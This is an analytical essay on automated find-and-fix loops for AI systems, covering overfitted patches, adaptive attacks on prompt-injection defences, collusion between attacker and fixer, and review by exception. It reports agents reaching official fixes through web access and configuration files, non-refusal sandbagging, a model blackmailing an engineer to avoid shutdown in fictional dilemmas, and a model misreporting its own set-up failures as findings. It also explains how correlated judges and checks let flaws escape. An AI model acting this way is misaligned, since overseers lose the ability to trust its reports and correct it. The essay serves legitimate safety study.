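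*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. Most of the patches failed even their own tests, but errors in the evaluation software had hidden the failures. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these errors. In tests of the PHP language, the patched version of PHP helped to judge its own results.

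Qi and colleagues corrected the errors and found far more plausible patches than correct ones. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) notes that most of the plausible patches amounted to a single change that deleted functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only delete, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the three earlier, more elaborate systems. A loop can't simply ban deletions, though, because all the correct patches from the earlier systems were also equivalent to deletions.

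In another 2015 study, Smith and colleagues ran GenProg and RSRepair on 998 bugs in small programs, then checked the patches with tests that the tools had not used. Many patches had overfitted, meaning that they passed the repair tests without meeting the program's wider requirements. These patches often broke functions that the repair tests barely covered, and tests with better coverage led to better patches. Patches by novice programmers overfitted too.

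The early systems had little understanding of the code they edited, so their failure rates don't carry over to language models, but their difficulty with searching does. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) studied two later systems. Wu, Feng and colleagues report that in this study, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Widening the search could reduce the number of correct repairs, because the system reached a passing but wrong patch before a correct one. A language model that samples many candidate patches likewise has more chances to find a correct fix, but also more chances to produce a wrong one that passes the tests.

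Stricter tests help, but Wu, Feng and colleagues warn that extra tests can reject valid repairs as well as wrong ones, particularly when the expected answer comes from the developers' own fix. In one study they cite, 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' code, and some changed a different part of the program.

### When the fixer can see the test

In October 2026, Le, Shi and Xing of Northwestern University published *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, a study of how current AI agents handle the same problem. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, they had a proof of concept, the project's existing tests, and the tests the maintainers had added when they fixed it. The maintainers' new tests served as held-out tests, which the agents were not supposed to see.

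A bug in PHP shows why the new tests matter. A function that builds lists crashed on certain mixtures of input types. The maintainers corrected the faulty type check, while an alternative patch raised an error for a whole group of mixed inputs, including some that PHP should accept. Both patches stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests, but the alternative failed the maintainers' new test.

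Le and colleagues gave the bugs to three generations of Anthropic's Claude models. They replayed each proof of concept ten times to catch crashes that happen only on some runs.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

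About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' tests. This is consistent with Team Atlanta's manual review, which found that 20% to 40% of patches were wrong despite passing. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so those tests did little to identify the wrong ones.

Le and colleagues conclude that repair quality is improving much more slowly than the crash figures suggest, but their results only partly support this. Between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, the pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9 points, more than the 12.5-point rise in crashes stopped. Repair quality did improve more slowly when measured by the proportion of failures eliminated. Opus 4.7 eliminated more than half of the failures to stop the crash, but only about 30% of the failures on the maintainers' tests. Those tests are also an imperfect standard, because some may reject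 a valid fix that differs from the official one.

Such comparisons depend on the denominator. The one-third figure for Opus 4.7 is a share of the patches that stopped the crash. *ExploreRepair* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) defines its "overfitting rate" as a share of all the vulnerabilities tested, and counts a patch as overfitted if it blocks the proof of concept but fails the project's unit tests. A fixer that rarely blocks the proof of concept will have a low overfitting rate, because few of its patches can count as overfitted.

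Le and colleagues also varied whether the agent could see the proof of concept, which comes close to a direct test of Goodhart's law. They used Sonnet 4.0 and 62 bugs in Go, where each proof of concept was a short, readable program. Seeing it helped the agent pass the replay test much more than it helped the agent repair the program. The share of crashes stopped rose from 69.4% to 95.2% (16 more bugs), while the pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4% (four more bugs).

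The same experiment on 25 bugs in C and C++ showed no such effect. The proof of concept in those cases was mostly an opaque file that gave the agent little information, and the bug report already included a trace of the crash. Each condition ran only once, so a difference of four bugs could be chance, though a difference of 16 is less likely to be. Attacks on language models are usually readable text, so a fixer that sees the planted email is probably closer to the Go case.

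Some agents passed because the test set-up gave them access to the answer. One had web access and fetched the maintainers' fix. Another searched the project's history and found an earlier fix that it could copy almost line for line. A third, in an early version of the set-up, read a configuration file that led it to the official patch. Le and colleagues point out that a human developer would also have searched the project's history, so these cases may not involve any intent to cheat. In a live loop, a newly found flaw has no official fix to copy, but a fixer could gain the same advantage by reading the held-out tests.

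Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the proof of concept from working but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That is too strong if the patch blocks an attack that people are already using, but false assurance is dangerous when the loop then marks the vulnerability as fixed. Developers also increasingly train new models on successful repair attempts, and the next fixer learns to write similar patches from every false accept in that data.

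### Attacking the repaired system again

One way to answer these objections is to let the attacker try again after the patch. P2PATCH, published by Iranmanesh and colleagues in October 2026, does this for known vulnerabilities in ordinary software. An attacking agent first turns a description of the flaw into a working proof of concept, and a patching agent repairs the software until that attack fails. The attacker then looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw in the patched version. Every attack that works is kept as a test, and the final patch must block them all. A program runs the attacks and records the outcomes, so neither agent certifies its own success.

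Iranmanesh and colleagues tried this on 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, mainly using Claude Haiku 4.5. In 41 runs, the attacker got past a patch that had blocked the original attack. A loop that relied on a single replay would have accepted all 41 patches. The attacker found 68 bypasses in total, and four runs were still producing new ones at the four-round limit. With three other models, the share of runs with a bypass ranged from 31% to 47%.

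Human developers make the same mistake. A widely used Java library once let a malicious archive write files outside the folder meant for them. In 2016 its developers added a check that each file's path began with the folder's name. But paths into a neighbouring folder whose name started the same way also passed the check, and the developers didn't fix this until 2025.

To measure the final patches, Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote 324 held-out attacks that the official fixes block. For each vulnerability, they calculated the share of attacks that a patch blocked, counting zero if no patch was accepted. The average was 0.847 for P2PATCH and 0.781 for the same model working in a single pass from the description alone. The two methods tied on 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities. The extra rounds of attack added 0.038 to the average, and giving the patching agent a working proof of concept added 0.027,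 though the 0.027 could be chance.

Extra rounds of attack helped more with routes that the official fixes had missed. For 40 of the vulnerabilities, Iranmanesh and colleagues had held-out attacks that still worked after the official fix. Average coverage of these attacks rose from 0.421 to 0.625, and the extra rounds accounted for 0.154 of the increase. They never lowered a score on either set. The full method cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a single pass.

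Iranmanesh and colleagues caution that a run ending without a new bypass shows only that this attacker failed within its budget. The 41% is an upper limit on truly different bypasses, because the program confirmed that each attack worked but did not check whether it was just a variation on an earlier one. People wrote the held-out attacks, which cover only some of the possible routes. The models may also have seen some of the vulnerabilities in training.

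The final patches blocked every held-out attack in the main set for 76 of the 101 vulnerabilities. Of the other 25, three had no accepted patch and about 22 had one that still left a known attack route open, even though two human reviewers had read every patch before accepting it. With another model, GPT-5.6-luna, the reviewers rejected 26 of the 92 patches that had passed all the automated checks. Renewed attack improves on a single replay, but a loop that used it without reviewers would still accept many bad repairs.

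The fixer can also start optimizing for a growing list of attacks, since it sees every attack on the list. Iranmanesh and colleagues avoid this in their measurements by hiding the held-out attacks from both agents until the repair is finished. A company that ran such a loop for months would find this harder. Each time it used the held-out results to choose between repairs or adjust the fixer, those tests would become a little less independent.

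### Replay and trained models

Developers of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have often tested them by replaying fixed collections of old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with attackers that adapted to each one. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the benchmarks differed between defences. Against two defences that only change the prompt, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

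These attackers had large computing budgets, and some could inspect the model's internals. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take, so their figures don't predict how often ordinary users would suffer an attack. The figures do show that a defence can resist almost every stored attack and still fail against nearly every determined attacker. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.6, which resisted every stored human attack but not all of the held-out automated ones.

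Training on cases that resemble the test can widen such a gap. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a flaw that needs no outside attacker. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The obvious fix was to generate thousands of similar dilemmas and train the model on good responses to them.

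Training Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the bad action cut its average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The repair was successful by the standard of the original test, but training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations.

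Kutasov and colleagues then tried training data that looked quite different from the test. In these conversations, the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas. The new data matched the earlier improvement on the original test with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. Two models could thus have nearly the same test score but not behave equally well elsewhere. The score was better evidence of good behavior in general for the model whose training had not imitated the test.

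The experiments used older Claude models, and Anthropic ran both the tests and the audits. Kutasov and colleagues chose models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic publicly described the dilemmas, so the models could not have learned the scenario from that description. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly on a narrow problem, such as susceptibility to a specific jailbreak. Before doing that, a find-and-fix loop would have to determine whether the planted email worked because of an odd phrase or because the model is generally ready to obey strangers.

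## Shared blind spots and collusion between attacker and fixer

In an automated loop, that diagnosis usually comes from a language model, and the same model may also write the attack and judge the result. Both agents in RvB ran on Gemini 3.0 Flash, and one CART run used Kimi K2.6 as attacker, target and judge. If the email assistant obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations but the attacker only tests emails, a fixer built on the same model may overlook invitations too, and the loop will then report that the assistant is safe. A reader of that report could not tell whether the attacker and fixer had both missed the flaw or had colluded to hide it.

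### Three meanings of collusion

People use the word "collusion" for three different things. A shared blind spot is an error that the attacker, fixer and judge all make because they are alike, without any intent or contact between them. A learned habit comes from rewards. If the attacker and fixer are both rewarded whenever a flaw is fixed, training can push them towards flaws that are easy to find and fix, even if neither system represents the other in any way. Deliberate coordination requires an attacker that can find a flaw and withhold it because it expects the fixer to cooperate.

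| Explanation | What happens with the email assistant | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | No component considers calendar invitations | The models miss the same flaws when tested separately, before any joint training |
| Learned habit | The attacker keeps submitting crude planted emails, which the fixer closes quickly | The narrowing appears during joint training and weakens when the rewards or the partner change |
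| Deliberate coordination | The attacker has a working attack and leaves it out | The attacker reports the flaw in other settings, but not when it expects a cooperative fixer |

When an attacker and a fixer miss the same flaw, that alone doesn't show whether they share a blind spot or are colluding. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tests whether programs written by different language models fail on different inputs. It includes a manual search for common faults because overlapping failures don't show whether the root cause is the same. Even a withheld attack doesn't prove collusion, since a model trained to be safe may refuse to write attacks and so leave flaws unreported.

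### When two checks are worth little more than one

Suppose an AI system has 1,000 flaws and two checkers each miss 10% of them. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses 10% of the 100 flaws that got past the first, so 10 flaws escape both. If the checkers tend to miss the same flaws, more will escape. For two checkers with the same miss rate *p*, the chance that both miss a flaw is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With *p* at 10% and *ρ* at 0.5, 55 flaws escape both checkers. With *ρ* at 1, the second checker catches none of the 100 flaws that the first missed.

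Copies of the same model can share most of their errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested whether three copies of a model could each work out what a teammate believed. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were wrong about 11% of the time, so if their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong about 0.15% of the time. They were all wrong 9% of the time, which made the three copies equivalent to about 1.11 independent observers. GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model, made more errors, but its copies corrected each other more, and three of them were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers.

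Using different models as attacker and fixer helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so not all of this agreement comes from similarities in how companies build their models. Whatever the cause, a flaw that is hard for every model to see will still escape the loop.

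Kim and colleagues also estimated that, on the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement rate on errors by 6.6 percentage points and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. These increases are modest next to a rate already around 40%, so buying the attacker and the fixer from different companies would remove only part of the problem. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. A buyer can't always tell which models are alike. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

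Later studies differ on how much a model's family matters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate quantities. The models' average errors on each question were strongly correlated (about 0.65 on outlier-resistant measures), but no more so within families than between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected the 200 most diverse groups of models. Models in these groups gave the same wrong answer as each other slightly less often than models in equally capable groups, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

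The rule for combining checkers also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, which was worse than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote discards correct minority answers because nobody can tell which minority to trust. A find-and-fix loop can sometimes avoid this problem by testing a finding directly. If one of 15 attackers finds that the email assistant will forward a contract, a program can confirm it from the outbox, even if the other 14 found nothing. For flaws that only a model can judge, the loop must still rely on something like a vote.

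Redundancy still helps when errors are partly correlated. In 1986 Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently by different people often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) looks for the same effect in 48 programs written by AI agents. Their faults were also correlated, but having three programs vote on each answer reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

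### Judges that resemble what they judge

Correlated errors are a particular problem when a model acts as judge. If the judge relies on its own knowledge, it will mark a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, especially models from the same company or with the same architecture as the judge. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they sometimes marked correct answers wrong.

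The main study of this effect is by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are right, so the study uses a measure, CAPA, that removes this kind of agreement:

CAPA = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is the probability that the two models choose the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option, and *c*ₑ is the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher scores mean more similar mistakes.

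Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers measured each model's true accuracy using the same questions in multiple-choice form. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the link remained after controls for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 marked 71% of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

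The judges in that study were open models that are now well behind the best. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, so there is little reason to expect progress to solve the problem.

Models can also misread the results of their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the everyday tasks of the research group Epoch AI. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. In a loop, an attacker that made this mistake would report a flaw in its own set-up as a flaw in the target, and a judge with the same tendency might accept the report.

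*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that earlier studies overstated self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own answers. Its explanation is that a judge that is unsure about a hard question will mistakenly favour many models' answers, including its own. Comparison with models of similar ability removed nearly all the measured self-preference on a set of mathematics problems, but on a general knowledge test 7 of 11 models still favoured themselves. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 judges favoured their own answers, 9 marked them down and 3 did neither to a measurable degree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down the most.

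Results for model families are just as mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found favouritism in 9 of 12 pairings among models based on Qwen. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favoured stories from their own family only slightly. Developers therefore have to measure the bias of the particular judge they use, on the kind of material it will judge.

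Hiding the author's name does little to stop a model from favoring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who had written each answer unexpectedly reduced this bias, but only by about 8%. The models apparently respond to features of the answer itself, which remain when the name is hidden.

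### One model in several roles

A loop could also ask the target to help attack itself. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well this works by splitting the attacker's job in two. After a failed attack, a critic explains why it failed, and a proposer writes the next attempt. Either role can go to the session in which the target just resisted the attack or to a separate session. All the roles in each comparison used the same underlying model, so the results reflect what each session had in its context rather than differences in ability.

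The tests used the DTap benchmark. Attack success is the share of tasks in which the benchmark's judge found that the harm had occurred. Direct misuse means a harmful request from the user, and indirect injection means an attack through planted text.

| Critic | Proposer | Overall attack success | Direct misuse | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
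| Target's session | Separate session | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

The target made the better critic because its session held the full record of the failed attempt, including tool results and some of the target's reasoning. When Kang and colleagues removed the reasoning, the success rate of later attacks fell by 6 to 17 points. They give no margins of error for the comparisons, which matters because the gain from using the target as critic was only 5.9 points. However, the direction was the same for every combination of agent framework and threat they tested in full.

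The target often refused when its own session had to write the next attack, raising the share of tasks with a refusal from 13.9% to 47.8%. Refusal was not the only cause of weaker attacks, because one set-up with GPT-5.1 refused only 3.6% of the time and still produced much weaker attacks. Kang and colleagues call this "non-refusal sandbagging" (performing below one's ability without refusing), but say they cannot infer a motive from it. Deliberate coordination would also produce weak attacks like these, so attack results alone are poor evidence for it.

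The effect was smaller with GPT-5.5, a newer model. Having the target write its own attacks lowered results by 2.4 to 10.6 points across four settings, compared with 17 points overall in the main experiment. In three of the four settings, the target working alone did slightly better than two separate sessions. The finding that targets are poor proposers of attacks may therefore reflect particular models and their safety training more than a lasting rule.

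A find-and-fix loop can underestimate a model's vulnerability if the model writes the attacks on itself. A developer who let the target write the attacks would have recorded a success rate of 46.2%, even though a separate attacker could beat the same targets 63.2% of the time. Retraining could widen that gap if the attacker and target share weights, because the attacker may also learn to refuse, as it did in Self-RedTeam. The drop in the measured rate would then overstate the target's improvement.

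Separate sessions take little effort and reduce this problem, and the target's diagnosis is useful. But a new session of the same model adds no new knowledge. Kang and colleagues used the same model in every role, so their experiment cannot show which flaws a different model would have found. CART's pairing experiment suggests there could be many, since the same target looked far safer against some attackers than against others. Kang and colleagues also did not test repairs, so it is unknown whether the target's diagnosis would help a fixer as much as it helps an attacker.

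### Rewards that favour easy flaws

Rewards can create new shared blind spots during training, in addition to those that exist before the loop starts. Suppose an easy flaw takes the attacker an hour to find and the fixer closes it 95% of the time, while a deep flaw takes ten hours and the fixer closes it 20% of the time. If both systems earn a point for each flaw found and closed, an hour spent on easy flaws earns an average of 0.95 points and an hour on deep ones earns 0.02. Training will therefore push both systems towards easy flaws. The loop's reports will look excellent, with many findings and a high repair rate, while the deep flaws remain.

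Suppose the attacker earns a point only if its attack still works after the repair. An hour spent on easy flaws then earns 0.05 points and an hour on deep ones earns 0.08, so the attacker does better by looking for deep flaws. This is the argument for opposed rewards like those of GPT-Red and its defenders.

RvB's adversarial loop also produced more reliable fixes than its cooperative set-up, but this evidence is only loosely related. Neither agent was trained between rounds, so the difference can't come from habits learned through rewards.

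Rival systems can still learn to coordinate. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) simulated a market in which competing programs set prices. Each program saw the prices from the previous period and learned by trial and error which price brought the most profit over time. The programs could not send messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they learned to keep prices high. With two firms, profits rose on average about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

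Calvano and colleagues then checked whether the programs had learned a strategy or had merely failed to learn to compete. They forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in response, which made the deviation unprofitable in most cases, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Economists expect this pattern of punishment and forgiveness from a cartel. Changing one party's behaviour and observing the other's would also help to distinguish a learned habit from a shared blind spot in an attacker and fixer. If the two merely had the same gap in their knowledge, neither would punish the other for deviating.

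The programs could coordinate because their rewards were not exactly opposed. Each gained by taking customers from the other, but both gained from high prices. No arrangement can benefit both sides in a strictly zero-sum game, but the rewards used in actual training may not be strictly zero-sum, and those in Self-RedTeam were not.

It is uncertain how far the pricing result applies to attackers and fixers. The simulated market was simple and stable, and the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. An attacker that trains against many changing defenders, as GPT-Red did, has less chance to learn to collude with any one of them. A loop with shared rewards is a bigger concern, because both sides can drift towards easy flaws without learning a strategy as complex as punishing each other.

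### Drexler's argument about diverse systems

No public find-and-fix loop has shown deliberate coordination between attacker and fixer. This is only weakly reassuring, because published evaluations mostly report attack and repair rates, which would not reveal such coordination. The debate about collusion is therefore mainly theoretical, and it began with concerns about far more capable systems.

Drexler (2019) makes the best-known case for optimism in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He considers systems that answer questions and check each other's answers, and concludes that people could use even superintelligent ones for work on AI safety, because collusion among them "can readily be avoided".

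1. A joint deception works only if every system that could expose it stays silent.
2. Silence is harder to maintain among systems that differ in their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles.
3. Developers choose those differences, and they can also limit what each system remembers and which other systems it can communicate with.
4. Developers can reward a system for exposing another's errors, so even a selfish system may gain more by reporting than by staying silent.

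In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler restates the argument and asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI. He claims that such conditions exist and that developers can create them, so an example of a badly designed group of systems colluding does not refute the claim.

Critics challenge the assumption that rewards can set very capable systems against each other. Unless their goals are exact opposites, the systems have something to gain by cooperating, and systems much more intelligent than their designers may find a way to do so that the designers did not foresee. The pricing experiments give this some support because even simple programs found a mutually profitable arrangement. However, a system that answers one question and keeps no memory of it may have no lasting goal for a partner to serve. The dispute is mainly about which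 description will fit future systems, and that depends on how developers train them.

A second criticism is that developers may be unable or unwilling to provide the required diversity. Most large language models learn from much of the same text. Copies of one model may have no reason to expose each other, so any number of copies should count as one source of information. Limits on communication are hard to maintain once models work across the internet, where much of their commercial value lies. One large model may also do the job better than several specialised ones. These objections don't refute Drexler's claim about what is possible, but they suggest that a developer in a hurry would be less likely to meet the conditions.

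The studies of correlated errors also bear on the argument, though such errors involve no intent to collude. If models from different companies often make the same mistakes, a critic with every incentive to report errors may still fail to detect them.

Some who accept Drexler's reasoning think it holds only with many systems and careful design, and expect an unrestricted pair of very capable systems to collude. A find-and-fix loop is closer to that pair, because it has only two or three roles and the published examples often fill them with one model or with models from one company. A short program that checks whether a contract left the outbox may meet Drexler's conditions better than any other part of the loop, since it earns no reward and did not learn from the same text as the attacker and the fixer. However, it can only catch the harms that someone wrote it to detect.

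## Sending people only the cases that fail verification

A find-and-fix loop still needs people, because a program can detect only the harms its author anticipated. Under review by exception, people review only the cases that the automated checks can't settle. With the email assistant, a person would have to judge the retrained model that failed one replay in 50, but nobody would look at the confirmation click, because it passed every check.

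### Scalable oversight

Review by exception is one response to a problem that AI safety researchers call scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans offices. The best way to judge its work would be to have someone inspect the office for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. Developers must therefore rely mostly on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and these don't perfectly match what people want.

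Amodei and colleagues suggest combining frequent quick checks of a cleaning robot's work with a few thorough inspections. The robot could request an inspection when it would learn most from one, or inspections could happen at random. The inspections help establish when the quick checks are reliable. They also give the robot a reason not to hide a mess under the rug, because a floor that only looks clean no longer guarantees a reward.

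In a find-and-fix loop, automated checks take less effort than human review but are less thorough. Under review by exception, people see only the cases that fail those checks, so they would never see a fix that hid a vulnerability from the checks instead of removing it.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses more on people's ability to supervise AI than on the time it takes them. It defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In the experiment, people answered hard multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without help. The results for each task came from only four people, after the researchers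 excluded one very strong participant from each group. Still, they suggest that people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, at least when they can question it.

For automated repair, people's limited time is the more immediate problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm people long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. *The Oversight Game* (2025) examines when people should apply resource-intensive oversight, rather than how. It proves that minimal oversight is compatible with safety guarantees if certain structural conditions hold. Review by exception is also a rule about when people should look, and it depends on its own conditions.

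### The argument for review by exception

The argument has four premises:

1. Skilled people have too little time to review every repair.
2. Repairs that pass the automated checks are nearly always right.
3. Most of the remaining errors are among the cases that failed the checks.
4. People judge those failed cases well.

If all of these are true, people do the most good by reviewing the failed cases and leaving the rest alone.

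Human reviewers are short of time. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Chrome's security team had received more bug reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025, and that sorting a single report by hand used to take 5 to 30 minutes or more. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a Mandiant guide, warns that teams who review every AI-generated alert by hand will soon suffer burnout or alarm fatigue.

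Human review is already declining in AI development. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line of code as the amount of code grew. The rate was far lower for code from automated accounts. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote of barely looking at raw code anymore.

So people can't read everything closely. It doesn't follow that the failed cases are the best use of the time they have.

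### Counting the errors that nobody sees

In Team Atlanta's results on 63 vulnerabilities in ordinary software, about 56 patches passed the automated checks with the best configurations. Of those, about 45 were correct and 11 were wrong.

Suppose a company had used one of these configurations in a loop with review by exception. A person would have seen the seven vulnerabilities for which no patch passed. The loop would have accepted patches for the other 56, including 11 wrong ones, so the person would have seen only seven of the 18 vulnerabilities that the fixer failed to repair correctly.

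In the table, the weakest configuration has the same count as the 2025 agent that *SoK* tested on the same vulnerabilities. The 2026 figures are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Fixer | Correct patches | Wrong patches accepted | Cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 2025 | 33 | 20 | 10 |
| Weakest configuration, 2026 | 36 | 24 | 3 |
| Best configurations, 2026 | 45 | 11 | 7 |

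The weakest 2026 configuration would have sent people the fewest cases, because more of its patches passed the checks. A manager who judged the loop by how few cases it sent to people would prefer this configuration to the best one, even though it left more than twice as many wrong patches in place.

An earlier experiment on Google's code had a similar result. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025), an agent called Passerine made 20 attempts at each bug. It produced at least one plausible patch for 73% of the bugs that automated tools had reported, but a valid one for only 43%. For about two-fifths of the bugs with a plausible patch, none of the patches was valid. The gap was smaller for bugs that people had reported (25.6% plausible, 17.9% valid). Passerine was deliberately simple, and the researchers counted a patch as valid only if it was equivalent to the developers'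 fix, so the experiment may understate what a good agent can do today.

Better checks could make the second premise true. But stricter filtering also leaves more cases for people to review, and reviewing by exception was meant to save their time.

Most of the errors could be among the accepted repairs, even if nearly all of those repairs were right. Suppose a loop handles 10,000 flaws, accepts 9,900 repairs and sends the other 100 cases to people. If 1% of the accepted repairs are wrong, 99 wrong repairs go unreviewed, almost as many as the cases people see. As the loop accepts more repairs, the error rate among them has to fall to keep the number of unreviewed errors from growing.

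The 145 wrong patches that passed the checks in Team Atlanta's test came from 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities. For the other 29, none of the ten configurations produced a wrong patch that passed. Reviewers could save a lot of time if they knew in advance which vulnerabilities were prone to wrong patches, but a clean replay doesn't show which group a vulnerability belongs to.

### Why false accepts go uncorrected

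When a patch fails a check, the fixer receives an error message and tries again. If a person settles the failed case, engineers can turn the decision into a new test or training example. A false accept leads to no retry and no new test or example, because the loop records it as a success. In the example above, the company's records would show 56 successful repairs and no sign that 11 were wrong.

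The company therefore couldn't calculate its error rate or tell which check needed strengthening. Reviewers see only the seven failed cases, so even if they judged all of them correctly, the company would still know nothing about the other 56.

Only something outside the loop can reveal a false accept, such as a later search, a customer's complaint or an attack. Google monitors Chrome's release branch for new crashes and regressions, which should reveal many patches that break a feature, but a patch that leaves a flaw open usually causes no trouble until someone exploits it.

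### How well people judge repairs

The failed cases tend to be the ones that are hard for AI to repair. In Team Atlanta's test, they were the vulnerabilities for which an agent had failed three times to produce a passing patch. The reviewer would often have to write the repair, rather than just approve or reject one.

People have an advantage when the right answer depends on facts outside the code. Czarniak distinguishes flaws that a program can confirm by observing a crash from those, such as authorisation errors, that depend on what the business intended. Internal documents may be out of date or contradict each other, so an agent that consults them can still get the intention wrong. For the email assistant, a program can check whether a contract left the outbox, but someone at the company has to say whether the assistant may send contracts to an outside law firm. This supports human review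 of unclear cases, but a repair can also pass every check and still be wrong for reasons only a person would notice.

#### The cost of judging a patch

Mierczuk and colleagues argue that reviewing AI patches may save little work. In a passage Wheeler quotes, they say that being confident a patch is fully correct often takes at least as much understanding as writing a correct one. They also expect reviewers to spend most of their time rejecting bad code.

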